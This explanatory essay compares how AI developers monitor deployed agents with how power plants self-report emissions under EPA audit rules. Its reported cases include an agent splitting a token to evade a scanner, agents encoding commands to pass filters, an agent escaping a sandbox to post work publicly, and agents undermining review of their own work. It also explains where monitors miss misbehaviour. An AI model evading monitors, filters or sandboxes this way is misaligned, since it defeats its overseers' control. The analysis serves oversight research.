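# When AI developers monitor their own deployed systems: what makes the reports trustworthy

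## How developers monitor their deployed systems, and what they report

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, continue to review what those models do after deployment, whether for users or inside the company. This is called behaviour monitoring. Much of it now concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for or that their instructions forbade. Tests before release catch some of this behaviour, but they cannot reproduce every situation that arises in use. Developers therefore log the agents' activity, search the logs for misbehaviour and publish some of what they find.

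Only the developer and a few embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company, see the evidence. The developer owns the logs, runs the tool that searches them, employs the people who check the results and chooses what to publish. Pollution control has for decades used a similar arrangement called self-monitoring, in which the regulated party takes and reports its own measurements. Environmental regulators have had time to learn how such reports go wrong, and they have added audits, data rules and penalties. How much those safeguards could help with AI depends on how developers produce their figures.

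### From a session to a published figure

Every figure that developers report from monitoring starts with transcripts, the records of sessions with an AI system that the company's servers can store. A transcript holds the inputs, the outputs, the actions the system took and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, which researchers call the chain of thought. The transcript of a coding agent that worked for an afternoon can run to hundreds of pages, and a large developer may collect more than a hundred thousand transcripts a day, so staff could read only a small fraction of them.

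A second AI model, called the monitor, does the first reading. It receives a transcript and a description of what counts as suspect, and it flags some transcripts for attention, often with a severity grade. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor examines, and the flag rate is the share of examined transcripts that it flags.

Reading everything with the best available model is expensive because the monitor has to process roughly as much text as the agent did. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers usually run cheaper monitors across most of the traffic and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. Two companies could therefore both report 99% coverage while doing very different amounts of checking.

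How much of a session a monitor considers at once also affects what it can catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran, so that the scanner never encountered the complete string. The agent stated this purpose explicitly in its written reasoning. A control that judges one action at a time can approve every step of such a sequence, and OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reads the whole session.

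Most published accounts describe offline monitoring, which means review after the agent has acted. An offline monitor can flag a leaked file but cannot stop the leak. The monitor OpenAI built after the token case, however, can pause a running session and prompt the user to check it.

Human reviewers check the transcripts that a monitor flags, so their time limits how many flags the system can handle. A monitor's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent transcripts it leaves unflagged. Suppose a company logs 130,000 sessions a day, almost all of them innocent. A monitor with 99% specificity would send reviewers about 1,300 false alarms a day, which would take more than 200 hours to review at ten minutes each. At 99.9%, there would be about 130 false alarms, taking about 22 hours. Companies can reduce the load further by raising the monitor's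 threshold for flagging a transcript or by adding automatic filters before human review, but either way they will also miss some true cases.

Reviewers decide whether a flagged case is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. The company then adds up the cases and decides what to publish, which may be a count, a rate, a few detailed examples or nothing.

The whole chain fits in one line of arithmetic. Let N be the number of sessions and p the share of them that contain real misbehaviour. Let c be the coverage, s the sensitivity of the monitor, and r the share of correctly flagged cases that survive the later filters and that reviewers confirm. If misbehaviour is as common in the traffic that the monitor skips as in the traffic that it reads, the expected number of confirmed cases is

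N × p × c × s × r

Readers of a report want to know how often the system misbehaves, but the company usually publishes something close to that rate multiplied by the share of cases its monitoring catches. A hundred confirmed cases in ten million sessions could mean that the system misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions and the monitoring catches nearly every case. It could also mean that the system misbehaves ten times as often and the monitoring misses nine cases in ten.

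### OpenAI's figures of March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model as the monitor. The model reviewed sessions after they ended, reading both the agent's tool use and its reasoning, and looked for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules. Suspicious cases went to human reviewers, and OpenAI said the more severe ones reached them within 30 minutes. It also said the monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from bespoke or local set-ups.

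Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported on their own. OpenAI found, among other things, agents that encoded their commands so that a filter would not recognise them, agents that called other copies of themselves to get round a restriction, and attempts to upload files to the public internet. The company attributed this conduct to over-eagerness to finish the task and reported no sabotage or scheming.

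These numbers are useful, though each supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, then 1,000 alerts is one in 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team can check carefully. The monitor also very rarely raises a false alarm at this level of severity, because even if all 1,000 alerts were false, its specificity would still exceed 99.99%. But high specificity doesn't show how many cases the monitor misses, since a monitor that never flagged anything would have perfect specificity.

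The absence of alerts at the highest level can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often the most serious misbehaviour occurs. By the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n independent trials, the approximate 95% upper limit on its true rate is 3/n. For 20 million sessions and a monitor that catches everything, the limit is one serious case in about 6.7 million sessions. If the monitor catches only one serious case in ten, the limit rises to one in about 670,000, or some 30 cases over the period. The absence of alerts is consistent with both limits, so readers need to know the monitor's sensitivity to tell which one applies.

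The agreement with employees' reports is the only March figure that bears on sensitivity, the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches. If the monitor and the staff found cases independently, the share of staff-reported cases that the monitor also flagged would be a fair estimate of sensitivity. But people notice a deleted folder or a strange message, and are unlikely to notice a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of working code, which a monitor may well have trouble with too. If so, both lists over-represent obvious cases, and the overlap makes the monitor look better than it is. The number of staff reports also matters, because a monitor that misses one case in ten would still catch all of a list of ten about a third of the time.

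Coverage depends on what the company counts as traffic. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the 99.9% figure referred to internal coding, and outside evaluators who worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 put coverage at 75% to 94% for agentic traffic from its strongest models and 99.2% for its coding agent Codex. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses OpenAI's claim alongside an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. Internal OpenAI models caused the incident, and OpenAI's monitoring missed it because the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. A company can have very high coverage for one kind of work and a serious gap in another, and a reader who sees only the percentage would not know about the gap.

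### What the companies publish now

OpenAI has published much more since March, in several forms. The July account quoted above describes one episode. OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and found behaviour that had not shown up in its tests before deployment. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the project's public instructions, which were to submit work through GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the work publicly.

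After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, added the monitor that reads whole sessions, and then restored limited access. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It did not state how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. It added that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the setting. Readers can learn a lot from this frank account about the kinds of failure to expect, but it gives them almost no basis for estimating how often those failures happen.

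In September 2026 OpenAI formalised how it reports misalignment, meaning model conduct at odds with what the model's makers intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will report, how it decides on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework limits the company's freedom to publish only flattering cases, because outsiders can check later reports against the stated criteria. The limit is weak, though, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI both wrote the criteria and applies them.

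The most detailed description of a monitoring system came in October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which lists four automatic layers before the human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside a model as it runs instead of the text it writes. Above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further stage of automated investigation. OpenAI also describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming of the monitoring itself. Because each layer passes on only part of what it receives, a single flag rate doesn't describe the whole system.

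Two later OpenAI documents describe this monitoring alongside the company's other safety work. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* covered the period from training to deployment, including how the company responds to incidents and discloses them. In December, *How we measure alignment* (2026) compared fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and acknowledged that each has limitations.

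Anthropic gives its main account in periodic risk reports. It tests its monitors by planting transcripts made to contain misbehaviour, and publishes the share that the monitors flag. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports a comparable figure from Anthropic for the monitoring of training, where its monitors reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task. This is a direct estimate of the monitors' sensitivity, which OpenAI's March figures don't include, but it holds only for hacks that Anthropic already knew about.

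According to the blog post *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic also admitted in its August 2026 risk report that it had left a pipeline for contractors' feedback without working safeguards, so traffic that should have raised alarms was neither blocked nor logged for manual review. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. Staff then read 62 that were tagged high-risk and did not come from red-teaming, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. The company's previous risk report, from February, had not covered this pipeline.

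The case partly supports self-monitoring, because Anthropic had kept the logs, went back to them and published the lapse. But even a company acting in good faith can assess only the parts of its operation that it thinks to include, and nobody reading the February report could have known that a part was missing. The reassuring result depends on the scan as well as the manual reading, because staff read only conversations with high-risk tags.

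Google has published less on this subject. When the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed the field in 2026, it knew of no developer besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had released information about offline monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have all disclosed something on a narrower question, whether a model's written reasoning is fit for monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares their disclosures and proposes four indicators: whether the reasoning reads as ordinary language (naturalness), whether it reflects what actually produces the model's answer (faithfulness), how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning. No developer reports all four, but each has been reported by at least one, so it is hard to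 argue that any of them is impossible to measure or too sensitive to release.

Public use is harder to monitor than internal use. Customers have a claim to privacy, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no transcripts. Developers do publish reports on people they have banned for fraud, hacking or propaganda, but these cover the conduct of users more than that of the systems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described a way of monitoring the systems themselves that OpenAI has tried. A reasoning model reads real conversations and uses people's responses to work out when the AI did something wrong and what it did. Nobody needs to list misbehaviours beforehand, so the method can find kinds that no one had thought of. However, it depends on users noticing the problem, and a user whom the system has successfully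 misled has no reason to complain.

### What outsiders can conclude

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* considers a misaligned model that uses its access inside a developer to do harm, for example by sabotaging research into the risks of AI. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published how well their monitoring would catch this.

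Its reason in Anthropic's case is that the company publishes how often its monitors flag planted test transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard what the monitor first flagged. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of planted transcripts, the filters keep 60% of those, and reviewers recognise as serious 70% of the ones they receive. The whole process would then catch about 38% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7), while the published figure would be 90%. These numbers are invented. The true gap could be large or close to nothing, and outsiders can't work it out from the first figure alone.

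GovAI objects to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports because a perfect match means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. OpenAI also uses planted transcripts, which could provide a better figure.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. A single average can hide an unmonitored corner, as the Hugging Face incident showed.
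2. Report the fraction of planted test transcripts that the whole pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those transcripts that the reviewers then escalate. Reviewers get tired, and a convincing explanation from an agent can talk them out of a correct suspicion.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection. For offline monitoring this is the period in which the damage can spread.
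5. Make the planted transcripts similar to the attacks that a misaligned model might really attempt, since the detection and escalation figures are informative only if they are.

The first three would supply most of the numbers missing from the calculation above. If a company reports ten confirmed cases in ten million sessions, with 95% coverage and a pipeline that escalates 40% of planted cases, a reader can divide 10 by 0.95 × 0.4 to estimate about 26 real cases, or one in 380,000 sessions. The estimate would be rough, but it would account for cases the company missed.

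Publishing this much could help a scheming model, because future models learn from public text and a table of deployment types with low coverage would show such a model where to act. This concern is reasonable for the fine detail of a monitoring system. It is weaker for the headline shares, because a model capable of exploiting them would probably look for gaps anyway, and because a company could give the breakdown to a regulator or an outside assessor in confidence. The fifth recommendation is the difficult one, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned models to compare with the planted ones. For now, the company that writes a planted transcript also judges whether it is realistic.

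Even with all five, the company would still be reporting on itself. A developer could plant easy transcripts, define coverage generously or make an honest mistake, and the published figures would look the same as sound ones. Regulators of air and water pollution have faced this problem for much longer.

### Self-monitoring in pollution control

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Under the Acid Rain Program, which the US Congress created in 1990, operators must fit their smokestacks with a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS), which the plant owns and runs and which records emissions hour by hour. Every quarter the operator sends the hourly record to the federal Environmental Protection Agency in a fixed electronic format, and a named company representative certifies that it is true. The agency checks the data and publishes them, so researchers,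 competitors and people who live near the plant can read them too. Similarly, since the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories and sewage works with a permit to discharge into rivers have sampled their own wastewater and reported the results.

Regulators accepted this for practical reasons. The alternative was to send a test crew, and a typical stack test consists of three runs of about an hour each. One test a year covers roughly 0.03% of the hours a plant might operate, and the operator usually knows the date. No agency had the staff to monitor every stack all year, whereas operators were already there and could pay for the monitoring. The Acid Rain Program had a particular need for complete records because it capped total emissions and let companies trade allowances, each worth one ton of sulphur dioxide, and that market works only if every ton is counted. Operators also benefited, since those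 with a credible count could choose how to comply, by fitting scrubbers, switching to cleaner coal or buying allowances.

The plant's operator takes the readings, but regulators decide which instrument qualifies, how often the operator must test it, what the operator must report when it fails and what form the record takes. The operator cannot replace a bad quarter's figures with a well-written account of lessons learned. AI developers mostly have that freedom, since they choose the monitor, the categories, the period and the figures. Readers who want to compare companies or years have to work with whatever the developers chose.

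Self-reports from industrial plants and AI developers can mislead because the instrument is inaccurate or because readings are missing. A plant's gas analyser may drift and read low, and a monitor model may fail to recognise a kind of sabotage that its instructions do not describe. Readings may be missing because the analyser was out of service or because an AI agent ran on a system that nobody had connected to the monitor. Random gaps do little harm, but both plants and AI developers may have gaps exactly where conditions are unusual.

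Records may also be false. Someone can enter a value for a test that never took place, or reclassify an awkward case so that it isn't counted. Finally, conduct may change under observation, so even an accurate measurement may not reflect normal conditions. A plant can burn cleaner fuel on the day of a test, for example. An AI system may itself behave differently when there are signs of a test, regardless of what the company does. Its written reasoning can also become a poorer guide to its actions. In the system card released with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's written reasoning was less reliable than it had been for an earlier model.

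The main difference between the two fields lies in what they measure. Sulphur dioxide has a unit and a standard test. A CEMS records the concentration of the gas in parts per million and the flow through the stack in cubic feet per hour, and the US rules turn these into a mass with a fixed formula:

pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration × flow

The plant is releasing about 1,990 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour, based on a concentration of 200 parts per million and a gas flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour. That is almost one US ton, so it uses up one allowance each hour. A second crew with its own equipment can sample the same stack during the same hour. If the two results differ by more than a small margin, at least one is wrong, and there are known ways to find out which.

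AI misbehaviour has no standard unit, so reviewers must judge whether an act belongs in the count. Among the misses that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, one agent, for no good reason, logged in to other running machines that belonged to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Another issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command happened to time out before it took effect. Low severity is a defensible grade for both, since no harm followed. A security officer who grades by what an agent attempted might rate both higher, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same transcripts without either making a demonstrable error.

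## Relative accuracy audits: testing a plant's monitor against a separate measurement

A US rule, 40 CFR Part 75, generally requires power stations to compare their monitors with a second crew's equipment once or twice a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the rule for the Acid Rain Program, and several later trading programmes have adopted it. Regulators call the comparison a relative accuracy test audit, or RATA. Its percentage score determines whether the plant may keep using its monitor's readings. The audit sometimes also produces a multiplier that raises all later readings.

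EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* points out that the allowance market needs accurate readings as well as complete ones. If a plant's monitor reads 5% low, the plant doesn't pay for 5% of the sulphur dioxide it emits, and nobody who trades with it can see this from its reports.

### How a crew carries out the audit

The procedure appears in J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule's technical specifications. A test crew brings its own equipment and samples the gas close to the plant's monitor. It follows a reference method, a measuring procedure that EPA specifies in detail. The crew usually samples at several points across the stack because the gas may not be evenly mixed. During the test, the plant burns its normal fuel at its normal load.

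Each run lasts at least 21 minutes. The crew records the start and end times and compares the average of its own readings with the average from the plant's monitor over the same minutes. An audit needs at least nine such pairs of averages, and the crew has to complete them within 168 operating hours, which is a week of continuous running.

Because the audit compares paired readings, an operator gains little by running the plant differently on the day of the audit. Burning cleaner coal would lower both readings and leave the gap between them about the same. The audit tests the monitor, whereas an ordinary stack test measures the plant's emissions on one occasion.

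Since March 2012, the test crew has had to come from an "air emission testing body", a firm that certifies its own conformity with ASTM D7036-04, an industry standard of competence. EPA created this requirement in 2011 (*Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*). As proof, the firm can provide either a certificate from a national accreditation body or a letter signed by one of its own senior managers. At least one qualified person must supervise the whole test on site. An audit remains valid even if the firm is later found not to have met the standard, so the standard has little effect once the test is over.

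### From nine runs to a score

For each run the crew subtracts the monitor's reading from the reference reading. A positive difference means that the monitor read low. Let d be the mean of these differences, S their standard deviation and n the number of runs. The calculation then has two steps:

confidence coefficient = t × S / √n

relative accuracy = (|d| + confidence coefficient) / reference mean × 100%

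The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. The confidence coefficient allows for chance, because with only nine runs the monitor's true average error could be somewhat larger than the error the crew found. Lower scores are better, and adding the coefficient means that erratic monitors as well as biased ones score worse.

Suppose nine runs give a reference mean of 200 parts per million (ppm) and a monitor mean of 192 ppm, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 ppm. The mean difference is 8 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 6 / 3, or about 4.6 ppm, so the relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6) / 200, or 6.3%.

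A second calculation tests for bias. If the monitor reads low by more than the confidence coefficient, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the operator must correct later readings with the bias adjustment factor:

bias adjustment factor = 1 + |d| / monitor mean

In the example, 8 exceeds 4.6, so the plant must apply a factor of 1 + 8/192, or 1.042. It must report a later reading of 180 ppm as about 187.5 ppm. If gas flows through the stack at 60 million cubic feet an hour and the monitor continues to average 192 ppm, the factor adds about 320 tons over 8,000 hours of operation, and the operator needs 320 more allowances. The flow monitor has a separate audit, which can lead to a second factor that multiplies the first.

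The rule automatically corrects only the errors that would save the operator money. An operator whose monitor reads high gets no correction, and so has a financial reason to find and repair the fault.

Some low readings are not corrected, however. If the standard deviation in the example were 11 instead of 6, the confidence coefficient, which allows for chance, would rise to about 8.5 ppm. The monitor would read 8 ppm low on average, as before, but no correction factor would apply because the shortfall would be smaller than the coefficient. The monitor would still pass, with a score of 8.2%.

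### The thresholds, and the price of missing them

A monitor passes if its relative accuracy is 10% or better. An operator must normally repeat the audit every two operating quarters, but only every four if the monitor scores 7.5% or better. Since a test crew costs money, this gives operators a reason to keep monitors more accurate than required. Quarters in which a plant hardly runs don't count, so a rarely used plant can go up to two years between audits.

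Plants with low emissions have a second way to pass, because a fixed percentage of a small number is a very tight limit. If the reference mean is 250 ppm or less, a monitor that fails the 10% limit still passes when its mean is within 15 ppm of the reference mean. This changes little at 200 ppm, but at 50 ppm a monitor that reads 36 ppm passes even though it is 28% low.

The bias test still applies to that monitor, and the formula gives a factor of 1.389, which would raise the reading from 36 to 50. But the rule lets operators of low-emitting units choose a default factor of 1.111 instead. That raises the reading only to 40, so the plant reports a fifth less than it emits. The underreporting in tons is modest because such a plant emits little, but the default is still an exception to the general principle that the rule corrects low readings in full.

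A failed audit makes the monitor's data invalid from that hour until the monitor passes another audit. Meanwhile, the operator must report substitute data, which the rule deliberately sets high and raises as the gap lengthens. An operator who misses an audit deadline has a grace period of 720 operating hours, about a month of continuous running, after which the monitor's data also become invalid. According to the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, EPA intends the extra allowance costs of substitute data as "a strong incentive" to test on time. These costs arise even if no official proves a violation or imposes a fine.

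### EPA's results for 2017 to 2021

EPA (2022) compiled the results of these audits over five years and published medians and test counts for the first and last of them.

| Measurement | Audits, 2017 | Median relative accuracy, 2017 | Audits, 2021 | Median relative accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 458 | 3.0% | 324 | 3.5% |
| Nitrogen oxides (emission rate) | 1,985 | 3.2% | 1,901 | 3.1% |
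| Carbon dioxide | 757 | 1.9% | 578 | 2.1% |
| Oxygen | 23 | 2.9% | 19 | 2.3% |
| Gas flow | 1,905 | 2.3% | 1,456 | 2.2% |

The typical monitor was thus well within both thresholds, and EPA found that most units qualified for the longer interval. Each score also includes the allowance for chance, so a monitor that scores 3% differs from the reference by slightly less than 3% on average.

EPA described accuracy as improving or stable for every measurement. The oxygen results fit that description, though with about 20 audits a year the change could easily be due to chance. For sulphur dioxide, the median was half a percentage point worse in 2021 than in 2017, which is small relative to a 10% limit but not an improvement.

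The analysis includes failed audits, so it is more informative than a count of passes. But it leaves out audits that passed on the alternative limits for low emitters, which are mostly the ones with poor percentage scores. The monitor that reads 36 ppm in a 50 ppm stack, for example, would not appear in the table. A median also doesn't show how inaccurate the worst monitors are, and in a market that counts every ton, a few very bad monitors can do more harm than many slightly inaccurate ones.

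### How far a good score can be trusted

The plant usually chooses and pays the people who test it. The Federal Register notice describes the crews as contractors who travel from plant to plant, often on dates fixed months ahead. A crew that wants to be hired again has a reason not to fail its customer, and studies of auditors in other fields have found that such incentives can matter. The test method limits what a lenient crew can do, because the crew must produce at least nine timed pairs of readings, and one reading in each pair comes from the plant's own data system. State officials often attend as observers. They or EPA's regional office can also ask for the full results on paper, according to EPA's *Summary Part 75 Administrative Processes Table 3*.

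The crew still has some choice, because it may carry out more than nine runs and discard up to three, as long as nine are left. Suppose that twelve runs against a reference mean of 200 ppm show the monitor reading low by 22, 21, 20, 14, 13, 13, 12, 12, 11, 11, 10 and 9 ppm. With all twelve, the relative accuracy is 8.4% and the plant must test again after two quarters. Without the three largest differences, it is about 6.4%, which qualifies the plant for the longer interval, and the bias adjustment factor falls from 1.075 to about 1.062. The plant must report the discarded runs too, so EPA can redo the calculation, but the lower factor still applies.

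Knowing the test date in advance matters more than being able to discard runs, because it lets the operator prepare the monitor. Under the rule's quality-assurance procedures, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023), the operator can adjust the monitor's calibration within set limits, have the crew make trial runs, adjust again and only then begin the official test. Once the test begins, nobody may adjust the monitor except to make routine daily corrections. The plant need not report trial runs to EPA if they stay within certain limits, but it must keep a record of them on site.

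The operator may also repeat the whole audit as often as needed to get a lower factor or a longer interval. This would help the operator slightly even if the monitor never changed, because chance alone moves the average shortfall in the worked example by about 2 ppm from one audit to the next. The best of three audits would on average show a shortfall of about 6.3 ppm instead of 8, and the factor would be 1.033 instead of 1.042. This would lower reported emissions by less than 1% and require two more audits, and EPA would see all three results in the quarterly report.

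EPA's medians describe monitors that operators had been free to prepare. The medians are good evidence that the equipment can measure accurately, but weaker evidence that it does so in an ordinary week. The minimum audit of nine 21-minute runs takes just over three hours, so even two a year cover about 0.07% of the year's hours.

The corrections also apply only to later readings. If an audit shows that a monitor reads 4% low, the correction factor raises readings from the next hour onward, but reports from the preceding months are not changed, even if the fault was already present. If an operator finds and fixes the fault while preparing for the audit, the audit results will not show it. Accuracy between audits therefore depends on other checks.

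### Checks between audits

The most frequent check is a daily calibration. The plant feeds the monitor two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one in the middle or upper part of its range, and compares the readings with the concentrations on the cylinder labels. If the monitor passes, its data are valid for the next 26 hours. If the error exceeds 5% of the span (roughly the top of the monitor's scale), the data are invalid until the monitor passes again.

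This daily test is looser than the audit. On a monitor with a span of 500 ppm, 5% is 25 ppm, so an instrument that read 25 ppm low throughout its range would pass every morning while reporting 175 ppm for a stack at 200. A quarterly linearity check catches some errors that the daily test misses. The plant tests the monitor three times with each of three gases, and the average error for each gas must stay within 5% of its true value or within 5 ppm, so the instrument that read 25 ppm low would fail.

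Both checks depend on correctly labelled gas, and so does the audit, because the crew calibrates its own analyser with gas from the same kind of supplier. A mislabelled batch could shift both instruments' readings by the same amount, so the readings would still match. The rule requires suppliers to certify concentrations to within 2%, and EPA has run a verification programme for producers since 2011.

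Testing the monitor with known gases also can't show whether the plant has put its probe in the right place. If the gas near one wall of the stack is cleaner than the rest, a probe placed there will give readings that are too low, even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated. The audit can catch this because the crew takes its own samples across the stack.

Operators also check gas flow monitors using data from ordinary operation. A plant that generates a given amount of electricity should send a fairly predictable volume of gas up the stack. Every quarter, the operator calculates the ratio of flow to electrical output for hours when the load was close to its level during the last audit, and compares it with the ratio from that audit. For large units, the average gap must be no more than 10% or 15%, depending on whether the flow figures include the bias adjustment. If the gap is bigger, the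 operator must investigate or repeat the audit. Operators can leave out some unusual hours, such as those with a different fuel or a rapidly changing load, but the check still uses at least 168 hours of normal running, far more than an audit does, and it would be hard to prepare for.

The plant carries out all of these checks itself. They work well against drift and breakdown, but are much less effective against deliberate deception, such as when staff tampered with the monitors at Berkshire Power, a gas-fired plant in Massachusetts. To guard against deception, state or federal officials can examine the monitoring system at the plant in a field audit. The rule also allows an extra relative accuracy audit at any time, so an operator can't be certain that the scheduled test will be the only one. How well this deters cheating depends on how often officials use the power. EPA says a failed or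 missing audit can prompt a field visit, but an operator who gets good scores dishonestly would not attract attention that way.

### The 2020 relaxation

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic kept test crews away from plants. Plants barred visitors, some housed key staff on site, and several states restricted travel. EPA had counted more than 1,500 audits at 1,033 monitoring locations in the second quarter of 2019, so it expected about 1,000 units to face audit deadlines between April and June 2020. Under the normal rule, plants that missed their deadlines would soon have had to replace real readings with inflated ones.

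On April 22, 2020, EPA issued a temporary rule without the usual period for public comment. The rule let a plant keep reporting its monitor's actual readings after a missed test if pandemic restrictions had caused the delay and the data were otherwise valid. EPA argued that the cost of substitute data could not get operators to complete a test they were unable to carry out, and that it could even push them to bring crews in when doing so was unsafe.

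The exemption was narrow. Plants still had to measure and report every hour, obey the same emission limits, and report substitute data when a monitor broke down or failed an audit. Operators had to notify EPA within five business days of missing a test and again after completing it, and to certify that they met the conditions. EPA published a list of the delays. In *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency*, EPA also told plants to mark each affected hour with code 54, so anyone who used the data later could pick out the readings that had counted as valid only because of the exemption.

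EPA expected no change in emissions. That was reasonable with respect to the plants' legal limits, but the audits exist to keep the measurements accurate. If a monitor had begun to read low in March, its plant could have under-reported for months and surrendered too few allowances. Because plants might run out of test gas, the temporary rule also covered daily calibrations and quarterly linearity checks, which would normally catch such a fault. These checks could therefore lapse at the same time as the audits. An operator with doubts about a monitor also had a reason to wait, since delaying an audit avoided the expense of failing it and cost nothing.

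EPA limited this risk mainly by making the exemption temporary. Operators had to test as soon as restrictions allowed, and the exemption expired on October 19, 2020. A plant that still had not completed its test could use any remaining grace period, and then had to report substitute data.

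## Testing an AI monitor when there is no standard measurement

Test crews can check a smokestack's monitor against a second gas analyser, but AI misbehaviour has no equivalent reference method. There are four main substitutes. Experts can read randomly drawn transcripts without knowing whether the monitor flagged them. Testers can plant transcripts that contain known misbehaviour. A different team can build a second monitor, or the developer can compare its monitor's flags with problems that users and staff report. None of these is as good as a second gas analyser, and they fail in different ways.

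### Correcting a flag rate

The relative accuracy formula measures a gap in parts per million. An AI monitor usually gives a yes or a no for each transcript, so it can either miss a real case or flag an innocent one. A reference has to measure both its sensitivity and its specificity, because the flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

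Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to "judges", AI models that assess the output of other models. A monitor is a judge that looks for misbehaviour.

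Suppose a monitor flags 0.12% of transcripts and has a specificity of 99.95%. Out of 100,000 transcripts it flags 120, of which about 50 are false alarms and 70 are correct. If its sensitivity is 60%, those 70 come from about 117 real cases, a true rate of about 0.12%. If its sensitivity is 20%, they come from about 350 real cases, a true rate of about 0.35%. The company would publish the same flag rate either way. At 60% sensitivity that figure is about right only because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

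Small errors in estimated specificity matter a great deal when misbehaviour is rare. To measure specificity, a developer might collect 10,000 transcripts that experts have confirmed as innocent and count how many the monitor flags. If the true specificity is 99.95%, the expected count is five, but chance could easily make it two or nine. For a monitor with 60% sensitivity that flags 0.12% of deployed transcripts, the estimated rate of misbehaviour would be 0.17% if the count were two and 0.05% if it were nine. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both specificity and sensitivity.

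Developers can mostly avoid the specificity problem by having people check every flag and remove the false alarms. They can then divide the 70 confirmed cases by the sensitivity to estimate the total number of cases. But they still need a separate estimate of sensitivity, because checking flagged transcripts doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed.

The correction is also of little use for a very poor monitor, because it becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In the example, a sensitivity of 2% would imply a true rate of 3.6%, and a sensitivity of 1% would imply 7.4%. No realistic test could tell those two sensitivities apart with much confidence.

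### Reading transcripts at random

Blind expert reading is the closest equivalent to the second test crew. The experts read the same traffic as the monitor but should not see its verdicts, because a reader who knows that the monitor found nothing may look less carefully. They can find misbehaviour that nobody thought to describe in the monitor's instructions.

This works well for common behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, describes a model judge that assessed 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work without permission in 1.9% of the sessions from a public data set. A random sample of 3,000 such sessions would contain about 57 cases, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

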